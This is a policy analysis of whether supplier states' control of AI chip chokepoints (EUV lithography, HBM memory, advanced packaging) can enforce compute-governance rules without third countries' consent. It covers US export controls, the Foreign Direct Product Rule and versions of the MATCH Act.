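# Whether Semiconductor Supply Chokepoints Make Third-Country Consent Unnecessary for Compute Governance

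## Compute rules, supplier states and third countries

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it runs on ("compute" is short for computing power). The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and has done so since October 2022, mainly to keep both out of China. Some researchers who fear catastrophic accidents or misuse would go further and limit the training of powerful AI systems in every country. Both approaches rely on the fact that a few firms in a few countries make the machines, processors and memory that advanced AI needs, and the governments of those countries can forbid the firms to sell. It is disputed whether those governments could enforce limits on AI without other countries' consent. Critics argue that countries which never agreed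 to the limits will find ways to evade them.

### Why chips are easier to govern than code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing compute. It compared the things an AI developer needs. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

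Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment, which makes it fairly easy to spot. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to others. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Sastry and colleagues call these properties of hardware detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and add a fourth, the concentration of supply. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan is the main manufacturer of leading processors, and three firms dominate the fast memory that sits beside them (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*).

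Rules on compute can also be narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) repeats an estimate from the earlier joint paper that top-end AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could restrict them without restricting the chips in phones, cars and laptops.

Consent still matters, however, because spotting a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding this out requires the owner to monitor the machines and report on them, and an owner abroad answers to a foreign government. Sastry and colleagues also listed diversion (chips reaching users or places their licence does not allow) and decoupling among the risks of compute governance from the outset.

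### Suppliers, targets and everyone else

Supplier states, chiefly the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, host the critical firms. China is the main target of the present controls. A third country is any state that is neither a supplier nor a target, such as Malaysia, Brazil or India. It may buy chips, host data centres that foreigners rent, or serve as a stop on a smuggling route.

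Nobody seriously disputes that supplier control requires the suppliers to agree among themselves, and the debate is over whether it also requires the consent of other countries. Belfield notes that the American controls rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments take part because they share concerns about Chinese capabilities and value their alliance with Washington.

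"Consent" is also too coarse a word for what a third country might give or withhold. It helps to separate three degrees of it:

- Acquiescence means not resisting a rule. European governments protested in 2018 when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that also hit non-American firms. Even so, Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, describe Europe's general stance towards such sanctions as acquiescence, since its governments still gained more than they lost from American dominance of finance.
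- Cooperation means actively helping to enforce a rule. Under the START arms treaties the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, a precedent that Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, draws on for AI.
- Acceptance means regarding a rule as rightful. The standard example is the norm against intervening in other sovereign states. Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, argues that governments largely take it for granted, which is hard to explain if they follow it only from fear or for gain.

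These degrees describe a state's stance towards a rule, but not why it complies. Hurd distinguishes three motives for compliance: fear of punishment, calculated self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate. Coercion requires expensive surveillance and breeds resentment, while compliance from self-interest lasts only as long as the benefit. Observers cannot tell the motive from the behaviour. A country might cooperate fully, opening its data centres to inspectors, purely because it wants the next shipment of chips.

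### Four things a regime might try to do

How much consent a regime needs depends on its task, and "enforcing compute limits" covers at least four of them.

The simplest compute rule is to deny chips, or the machines that make them, to a state or a company. A seller can do this alone, without the buyer's agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would allow sales to its members and forbid them to everyone else. A third country's agreement matters if a company there buys the chips lawfully and passes them on, because the local authorities are best placed to catch the reseller.

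Tracking chips means recording where each one goes. This too starts in the suppliers' own territory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that a monitor would have to watch. Once a chip has crossed a border, the record's accuracy depends on the owner's reports, unless the chip has a built-in way to verify its location.

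A regime might also limit how owners use their chips, for instance by forbidding training runs above a set amount of computation. Supplier states could impose some of these limits before export. Belfield describes chips with built-in limits on how many can work together, and others that slow down or stop unless an outside party keeps renewing a cryptographic certificate. More demanding designs require inspections inside the host country, whose government can refuse to admit the inspectors. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat use as under control when every chip sits in a facility monitored by tamper-proof cameras and inspectors with continuing physical access, with a complete shutdown as the last resort.

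The remaining task is to verify that no other chips exist. Satellites can be used without the country's permission, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that they reliably detect data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Surveillance aircraft need access to the country's airspace, and monitoring electricity use requires the utility's help. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder can be traced too, but that would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They consider this search the part of enforcement most likely to fail as violations come to require less computing power.

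### The sufficiency claim

The sufficiency claim is the view that supplier control can enforce compute rules whether or not third countries consent. In its strong form, their consent is never needed for any of the four tasks. In its weak form, it is not needed for some years, or for some of the tasks.

Farrell and Newman supply the theory behind both. Global networks of finance, information and production tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). They call this weaponized interdependence.

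Belfield comes close to the strong form for chips. He proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that fail to meet international safety standards could not import large quantities of leading chips. Because all the makers are in a handful of allied countries, the agreement "only needs the active participation of a small group". Belfield also argues that supply is unlikely to disperse soon, because its concentration took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that buyers cannot escape the restrictions by stockpiling, because a chip falls behind the frontier within a few years. Importers would then comply in order to keep buying. Supply is also more concentrated than in nuclear trade. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, whereas each type of dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers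 Group covers has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

But Belfield does not fully hold the strong form of this claim. Belfield refers only to "the foreseeable future", expects some smuggling, and anticipates complaints that the arrangement is as unfair as the nuclear treaty. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are likely to resent it. Belfield also envisages audits and inspections of data centres, which require the importing state's cooperation, even if suppliers secure it in exchange for chips.

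Koopmanschap and Barten offer a cleaner defence of the weak form. They judge that control of the supply chain is technically sufficient today to keep newly made chips inside a regime, since in the worst case the authorities could halt production. This covers denial and the tracking of new chips, but not finding chips already sold. They also leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of the analysis and warn that these may limit control before the technical constraints do. That is a large omission for the question of consent, because a government's unwillingness is one of those frictions.

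The strong form of the claim is false if a third country can block even one necessary task. The weak form can survive several such failures, and the question is then for how many years and for which tasks it holds.

### Three predictions from the other side

Critics of the sufficiency claim often combine several objections into one. The objections are easier to test separately, since any of them could be right while the others are wrong.

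One prediction is that denial of supplies, or the fear of it, will lead states to start or speed up indigenous programmes, which are state-backed efforts to make at home what foreigners might refuse to sell. Farrell and Newman point to the American decision in 2018 to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers, which appears to have led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. But governments also subsidise chip industries for other reasons, such as jobs and prestige, so the existence of a programme is weak evidence that denial caused it. A programme matters for compute rules only if it yields useful chips. China is also a poor guide to most third countries, few of which have anything like its industrial base.

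Another is refusal of verification, since states that had no say in a rule will keep inspectors out. This takes no engineering talent, so it is open to countries that could never build a chip plant. Barnett thinks outsiders could manage a few non-complying states through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, but that enough untracked hardware in such places could make tracking infeasible. Barnett classes refusal as reversible, since a government can change its mind, and the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse. But states also refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to how a rule was made. For example, a government that helped write the treaty may still not want foreigners in its military data centres.

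A state's control over a network can also erode over time. On Farrell and Newman's account, other states stay in the network only while they gain more than they lose by staying. Small workarounds can weaken the network slowly, and the controlling state loses control fastest if its own allies leave, because they are the ones able to build alternatives. Hurd gives a reason to expect such erosion from coercion in particular, since each use of it makes voluntary compliance less likely the next time. But leverage over compute would shrink even if every state cooperated willingly, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates that Barnett collects. Critics therefore have to show that coercion causes a further loss of leverage beyond the one caused by better algorithms.

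Defenders of the weak form can accept the prediction of erosion most easily, because it only limits how long their claim holds. Refusal of verification is a harder problem for them because it could defeat a regime from the start.

### Evidence from one kind of regime, questions about another

Most of the evidence comes from American export controls, which are national-security measures aimed at China. A safety regime that covers everyone is still a proposal, and it would differ from these controls in ways that affect how well the evidence applies to it.

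Barnett describes one version, in which states would ban training above a threshold, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new production, and let rivals verify all of this. The United States would have to accept the same checks as China. Success would also be judged differently. An export control that leaks can still be worthwhile if it slows the target down, and in 2024 Belfield described the known diversion as relatively small and insignificant. In a safety regime, the absolute number of unmonitored chips would matter, because enough of them for one large training run may undermine the whole arrangement, even if they are a tiny share of the world's stock.

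The record of the export controls is good evidence of whether supplier states can maintain a common policy, how many chips reach restricted buyers through third countries, and how long a determined government needs to replace a foreign machine or part. These are facts about industry and enforcement, so they should carry over fairly well to compute governance.

Evidence about political reactions carries over much less well, and it could overstate or understate resistance to a safety regime. Governments may resist a rule that protects one power's lead over another more than they would resist a rule that also bound the states that wrote it. But a safety regime would require far more of them. Export controls mostly require a third country not to pass chips on, whereas a ban on dangerous training would require it to give up some of its own projects and admit inspectors to prove it. Hurd's point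 about motives also applies here, since a government that follows American export rules because it wants American chips might still turn the inspectors away.

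## How lithography, fabrication and memory limit the supply of AI chips

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the calculations that AI models repeat in enormous numbers, and it is sold with fast memory attached. The supply chain for advanced chips has more than 1,000 steps, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021). Much of the supplier states' leverage over AI comes from five of these steps: design software, lithography, fabrication, memory stacking and packaging. The leverage from each depends on how long a buyer would need to replace a supplier that stopped selling.

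### From a design to a finished accelerator

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration along the AI supply chain and finds that one firm, Nvidia, supplies about 86% of accelerators. Nvidia owns no chip factory. Production starts when its engineers describe the circuit in code. Design programs then turn the description into a layout of billions of transistors and check that the factory can print it. Three firms hold 74% of the market for these programs. A newcomer would struggle most with the check, because it relies on a rulebook (the process design kit) that the factory writes for each new manufacturing process. A software maker has to work with the leading factories for years to keep up with these rulebooks.

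The factory then uses a lithography machine to project the layout onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The top models sell for €320 million to €400 million each, according to *ASML’s Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*.

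ASML itself depends heavily on suppliers. According to an article on longform.social about the company's annual report, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of its optics. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists 5,100 suppliers and €4.7 billion of research spending in one year. Even with these resources, ASML worked for almost ten years on High-NA, its newest type of EUV machine, before a customer received the first one that met the full specification. A rival would first have to match the previous generation, and to find or build its own sources of mirrors and lasers. ASML is also still improving its standard EUV machine, which now processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the model before it.

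Between lithography exposures, the factory deposits thin films, etches them and implants impurities, repeating the cycle layer by layer for months. Whether production is profitable depends on yield, the share of chips that work. High yield is hard to reach because small losses at each step compound. In a simplified process with 1,000 steps, if each step leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, about 37% survive all of them. If each step leaves 99.99% intact, about 90% survive. Engineers find the remaining faults by running wafers, measuring them and adjusting the equipment, and much of what they learn is never written down.

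Unit costs fall as a firm's cumulative output grows, which economists call learning by doing, so new entrants face higher costs than established firms. Akimitsu uses this idea to explain why China dominates mineral refining, and it applies at least as well to chip factories. It also helps explain why established manufacturers stop developing more advanced processes. GlobalFoundries, the leading contract chipmaker with factories in the United States, announced in 2018 that it would not advance beyond its 12-nanometre process. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge processor manufacturing at 92%, a figure from a 2021 study. TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, so the current share may be somewhat lower.

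AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly. Manufacturers make HBM by thinning chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacking eight or more of them, and connecting the layers through thousands of tiny vertical channels. One bad layer can ruin a stack. Skill in making ordinary DRAM helps but is not enough. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts the Chinese firm CXMT's share of the DRAM market at 10%, but its HBM table lists only SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

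The buyer also has to qualify the memory, which means testing that it runs reliably with a particular processor. According to the research firm TrendForce, even the market leader, SK hynix, had difficulty in 2026 matching the data signals of its newest generation, HBM4, which delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter (reported in Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

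The last step, advanced packaging, mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin base with far denser wiring than a circuit board. TSMC does about 90% of this work, so a company that obtained its processor and memory elsewhere might still need TSMC to join them. That figure may slightly overstate TSMC's share, because it refers to CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own process, and may exclude competing methods such as Intel's.

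### Measuring concentration

Akimitsu compares these steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²) and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

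HBM is a convenient example because only three firms sell it. Counterpoint Research estimates that SK hynix had 57% of the market in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. The index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, which is Akimitsu's figure. By the second quarter of 2026 the shares were 50%, 33% and 18% (they total 101% because of rounding), and the index had fallen to about 3,913.

| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
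|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (SK hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The packaging score is 90², or 8,100, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of small firms that the source does not list separately. This makes the score a lower bound, but a close one, since it would rise only to 8,200 if one company held the whole remaining 10%.

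For export policy, counting countries can be more useful than counting firms. SK hynix and Samsung compete with each other, but both answer to the South Korean government. Treating them as one supplier raises the HBM index for late 2025 from 4,174 to 6,682. It also reverses the trend, because South Korea's combined market share rose from 79% to 83% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, even though SK hynix lost 14 percentage points.

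### What market share leaves out

Akimitsu warns that a high share need not bring market power where entry is easy or the buyer is powerful. Gallium, a metal that some chips require, is one of the study's own examples and illustrates the difference. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and the index for gallium is 9,804, almost the same as for EUV machines. But gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment to plants that already run, whereas no one has unused capacity for making EUV machines.

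China, the main target of the chip controls, has chokepoints of its own, including gallium. It began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds only about 0.1% to that cost, but a manufacturer that cannot get the input at all cannot make the product. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with such inputs is lost supply, so leverage is best measured in time.

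A cut-off harms a buyer from when its stocks run out until it has a working replacement. A company that holds six months' supply of memory and needs two years to bring in another supplier would go 18 months without any. Stockpiles of finished chips soon become outdated, as Belfield argues, but a factory that already owns lithography machines can go on producing chips for as long as it can keep the machines running.

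Switching takes time even when another supplier exists. A company that moves a processor from one factory to another has to redo much of the layout, because each factory has its own design rules. For memory, the time depends mainly on how quickly customers can certify the new supplier's products. In September 2025 analysts expected Samsung's share of the HBM market to pass 30% in 2026 as more customers certified its products, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung set to capture over 30% of HBM market share in 2025* (2025). Its share had passed 30% by the second quarter of 2026.

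*Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) quotes SK hynix as saying that its advantages in yield, quality and customer trust "cannot be replicated in a short period of time". That is hard to reconcile with Samsung's jump from 21% to 33% in a single quarter. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. But Samsung was already one of the world's largest memory makers and had sold earlier generations of HBM, so SK hynix's remark is much more plausible when applied to a company without that experience.

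Akimitsu argues that the high scores reflect real bottlenecks, because each market is a single step for which users have no substitute. This is true for a company that wants to sell the best accelerator, but a government that only wants a lot of computing power can also settle for less efficient chips. Like China, it can use DUV machines, expose the same layer several times to get finer patterns, and accept lower yields and higher electricity bills. ASML's monopoly on EUV therefore extends only to making the most efficient AI chips.

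The fallback has chokepoints too. ASML has roughly 90% of the lithography market, and Khan recommended in 2021 that the United States and its allies restrict the most advanced DUV machines along with EUV. That would cost more than restricting EUV alone. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030 as demand for EUV* reports that EUV machines brought in only 48% of ASML's system revenue in 2025 and that China is the company's largest market, ahead of South Korea and Taiwan.

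### Belfield's comparison with nuclear suppliers

The best argument that supply chokepoints make third-country consent unnecessary comes from Belfield, who writes that many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59. Belfield takes the nuclear figures from a 2019 work by Doyle. The group is made up of governments that coordinate their export rules for nuclear goods.

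The number of manufacturers matters because each one is another place where a ban can fail. Its government may decline to join, or a buyer may deceive its sales office. Suppose, for illustration, that each manufacturer independently has a 5% chance per year of supplying a banned buyer. The chance that at least one does so is about 14% with three manufacturers, 26% with six, and 95% with 59. Governments have tried for decades to restrict goods made by dozens of companies. If those restrictions are worthwhile, restrictions on EUV machines probably are too, because they should be far easier to enforce.

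The comparison is weaker for some steps than for others. A market of six equal-sized firms would score 1,667 on the concentration index, and design software is not far above that at 2,030. Silicon wafers are also closer to the nuclear pattern, since it takes five firms to reach 90% of the market. Belfield's point is strongest for EUV, packaging and HBM, which is enough for the argument because an accelerator needs all three.

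Belfield also expects the concentration to last, because several near-monopolies have kept high margins despite other companies' attempts to compete. SK hynix has since reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. Such margins show how hard it has been to enter the market so far, but they also give governments and investors a strong reason to keep trying.

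For now, shortages further reduce what suppliers lose by refusing a buyer, because another will take the goods. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reports ASML's warning that its planned output will not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. But the memory market has historically gone through booms and busts. In a slump, suppliers would lose sales by refusing a buyer and would have more reason to lobby against doing so.

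The number of governments needed to deny supply depends on the production step. The Netherlands can block sales of EUV machines on its own because the only supplier is Dutch. When a step has rival suppliers in different countries, all of their governments have to agree. A ban on HBM needs both South Korea and the United States, since a buyer refused by Samsung could turn to Micron.

This structure makes it easy to stop production but harder to run a lasting regime. Belfield's agreement would reward compliant countries with chips, so every step of the supply chain has to keep working. Khan lists Germany and the United Kingdom, along with the five main supplier states, among the countries with important strengths in the chain. Having few suppliers means fewer governments have to agree, but each has something close to a veto, because a state with even one indispensable firm could hold up supplies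 to win concessions from the others.

Some third countries are already part of the supply chain. Malaysia received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, according to export data reported by Kwon. HBM is useless on its own, so most of it presumably went to plants that assemble or test chips. Malaysia could not build a competitive accelerator from it without foreign processors, and the supplier states could redirect the shipments if they had to. Until they did, anyone tracking chips from the factory onwards would need the Malaysian authorities to cooperate.

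The larger weakness is that denial is only one of the four tasks a regime might take on. Concentration also helps with tracking, at least until chips leave the factory. It does not help determine what an owner computes or whether a country has chips from another source. Belfield's nuclear analogy supports this point. It pairs the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the proposed chip agreement with a similar agency for AI. Nuclear inspectors enter a country under agreements that its government has signed, so the nuclear regime offers no example of export restrictions replacing inspection. Suppliers with more control over supply might get more governments to admit inspectors by making chips conditional on it, but they would still need those governments' consent and would be using their leverage to obtain it.

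### Controlling machines and controlling chips

Supplier states can refuse to sell chips or the machines that make them. These two controls work on very different timescales.

Chipmaking machines are few and conspicuous. ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, including measuring and inspection equipment, while the world has about 20 million leading AI chips. An EUV machine also needs the manufacturer's engineers to install it, which makes secret resale difficult. But refusing to supply a machine affects chip supply only after a delay. Chips from a new production line go on sale more than a year after the machines are delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML also began 2026 with a backlog of €38.8 billion, more than its sales in all of 2025. A government that blocked new orders today would hardly affect the supply of chips in 2027.

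*ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Together, the two increases would let it build 69% more machines a year. Whoever decides where those machines go will largely decide which countries can make leading chips around the end of the decade. Supplier states could also hold back the expansion, which would limit the growth of computing power everywhere, including in their own countries.

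A supplier has less control over machines that a factory already owns, but it keeps some through maintenance, spare parts and upgrades. These brought ASML about €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. This revenue grew by 26.2% that year, according to ASML's *Financial performance*, partly because customers had more machines to maintain. If ASML withdrew its support, output would probably decline gradually as parts wore out. The speed of the decline would depend on the factory's stock of spares and whether its engineers had learned to do the repairs.

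A ban on finished chips takes effect immediately, because the buyer misses the next delivery. But officials must judge each shipment and each new customer, and check whether the rules still cover each new chip model. If one large order gets through by mistake, the buyer can use those chips for years.

Khan's 2021 proposal combined restrictions on chipmaking machines with narrower restrictions on chips. The machine restrictions would keep China dependent on imported chips, which would make the chip restrictions effective. Khan wanted to keep allowing most civilian chip sales and to refuse only those for dangerous uses, such as nuclear weapons design or AI-enabled surveillance. The plan relies on the machine controls holding, because refusing to sell a country foreign chips achieves much less once it can make good enough chips at home.

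Most third countries, including Brazil and Malaysia, have no leading-edge chip factory, so refusing to sell them EUV machines would change little for years and would require nothing from their governments. Controls on finished chips would affect them more and could require their governments' help, because companies in these countries buy the chips, rent them out and sometimes resell them.

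## How the United States extends its controls to foreign suppliers, and what limits them

Rival suppliers of the same machine or memory are often based in different countries, so stopping a sale usually takes several governments. The United States can partly avoid this through its Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which requires an American licence for some goods that foreign companies make abroad, because American technology helped to produce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, decides whether to grant these licences. If the rule worked everywhere, Washington could close the chokepoints without agreement even from the other supplier countries.

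### How American law reaches a Korean memory stack

The FDPR dates from 1959 but had little effect on the chip industry until 2020, when BIS used it to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese firm Huawei. BIS has since added versions of the rule for different goods and buyers. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

Suppose a Chinese designer of AI chips wants to buy a stack of HBM that SK hynix makes in South Korea. Whether American law applies depends on what the stack is, how SK hynix made it and where it is going.

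BIS classifies HBM by dividing a stack's bandwidth by its area, and controls anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres scores about 7.3. The limit covered every HBM stack in production at the time, though some of the slowest qualify for an exception.

A foreign-made product has a sufficient link to American technology if a major piece of equipment in the factory is itself a product of that technology. Memory makers everywhere use machines from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so in practice every memory stack meets this test, even if it contains no American parts.

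The last condition is that the stack is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company headquartered in one. US law then treats the shipment much like an export from the United States. SK hynix must apply to BIS for a license before shipping, and BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless the applicant can show a good reason for the sale. The South Korean government has no formal part in the decision.

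BIS issued a similar rule for chipmaking machines on the same day. It covers listed types of foreign-made equipment, and a machine can qualify because it contains a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. Normally, a foreign product sold to China comes under US law if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. BIS also cut that threshold to zero for some of the listed machines.

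But the rule for machines exempts shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which already had their own export controls. South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list. So the United States did not apply its broadest claim of jurisdiction to Japan and the Netherlands, the two allies whose toolmakers mattered most, and relied on their governments instead.

### Why foreign companies obey

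Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction without going to a criminal court. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7 million drives made abroad. Seagate had read the FDPR as not covering its drives, while its two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei.

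Losing access to American goods is a bigger threat to most foreign suppliers than fines. BIS can forbid anyone to send a company American goods. It did this to ZTE in 2018, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. SK hynix could not run its factories for long without parts and support from American toolmakers. Companies therefore tend to comply without pressure from their own governments. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei in May 2020, although Huawei had provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019.

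A rough model shows which companies this threat can control. Let *s* be the share of a company's revenue that comes from forbidden customers, and *p* the chance that the United States catches it selling to them and shuts it out of business. If it complies, it keeps 1 − *s* of its revenue. If it defies the rule, it can expect to keep 1 − *p*. Compliance pays when

*p* > *s*

A toolmaker that earns 20% of its revenue in China should comply if it puts the chance of punishment above 20%. The chance is easily that high for lithography machines, which are hard to hide because they are huge and need the maker's engineers on site. A trading company set up to resell banned processors might earn 90% of its revenue from them, so it would comply only if it put the chance of punishment above 90%. Its owners can also close it and open another. The model ignores fines, profit margins and loyalty, but it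 explains why the FDPR works much better on the few firms at a chokepoint than on the many small intermediaries further along the chain.

It also leaves out the company's own government, which can order it to ignore the American controls. This happened in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by extending its sanctions to European firms that made turbines and compressors under American licences. France and Britain ordered companies on their territory to honour their contracts, and the companies shipped. The United States punished several of them, then lifted the sanctions that November, after five months. A repeat is unlikely, because European governments wanted the gas, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments share at least some of the American worry about Chinese chips. But the case shows that companies' compliance depends on their governments choosing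 not to interfere, so the FDPR requires a supplier state's acquiescence even when nobody asks for it.

### Chokepoints that no single state holds

The United States owns only some of the chokepoints, although the FDPR can make it look like the sole owner. ASML's EUV machines combine light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego with German mirrors and lasers. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes nearly all the equipment that coats wafers for EUV exposure. After exposure, the wafers go through etching and inspection machines that are often American.

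The Netherlands could use the logic of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to claim jurisdiction over every leading Nvidia processor, because they are all made with Dutch lithography machines. The Dutch government has never tried, for economic and military reasons rather than technological ones. The American market is far larger, international banks depend on access to dollars, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. The American advantage comes from these wider ties as much as from US toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam.

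In October 2022, the United States restricted its own toolmakers before the other supplier countries acted. Japan's matching rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September 2023. Chinese factories used the delay, and the gaps that remained afterwards, to buy machines. According to ASML's results, China's share of the company's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first quarter of 2024. Part of that increase came from older orders that ASML had been slow to fill, but the delay still let Chinese factories install equipment they can use for many years.

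### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would set a deadline for closing such gaps. The version introduced in early April 2026 gave allies 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. If they did not, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies. That version would also have banned sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

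The bill's main House sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, offered a rewrite on 20 April. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out a fixed sequence:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, American agencies list the "key chokepoint" equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume and at comparable quality. They also list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
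2. American diplomats meanwhile ask each ally to ban that equipment for all of China, with exceptions for existing foreign-owned factories, and to require licences for servicing machines at the listed plants.
3. By day 240 the agencies either certify to Congress that every ally has complied or name those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy agree.
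4. If any ally falls short, the Secretary must bring its equipment under American control. BIS then writes directly to the heads of the foreign companies to explain their obligations and the penalties.

The fallback goes further than the existing FDPR because it covers foreign products with any controlled American content and presumes that every chip inside a machine has an American link. The Secretary may also withdraw the exemptions that allies now have. The United States could also restrict what foreign toolmakers do with American components, for example by allowing an American supplier to sell light sources to ASML only for machines that are not going to China. That is a more credible threat than cutting ASML off altogether, which would also stop deliveries to Intel and to TSMC's plant in Arizona.

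The exception for existing foreign-owned factories matters most to South Korea and Taiwan. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC run plants in China, and the bill would let those plants keep receiving equipment as long as their owners stay the same.

Baumgartner defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes key chokepoint equipment and is not a country of concern, whether or not it is an American ally. American toolmakers manufacture in Malaysia and Singapore, so both countries could fall under the deadline if the agencies put the products made there on the list. Each would then have to pass its own export controls or accept American ones.

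In June Baumgartner proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the 240 days but required the agencies to consult allies when drawing up the equipment list. It also let the agencies report to Congress in confidence, which would spare an ally the embarrassment of a public failure. By December negotiators had gone back to 150 days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

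| Version | Time for allies to align | Servicing of machines at restricted Chinese plants |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, April 2026 | 150 days | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal (Senate text) |
| House substitute, 20 April | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence needed |
| Proposed addition to the defence bill, June | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence needed |
| Negotiated text, as Faisal reports it | 150 days | US permission needed |

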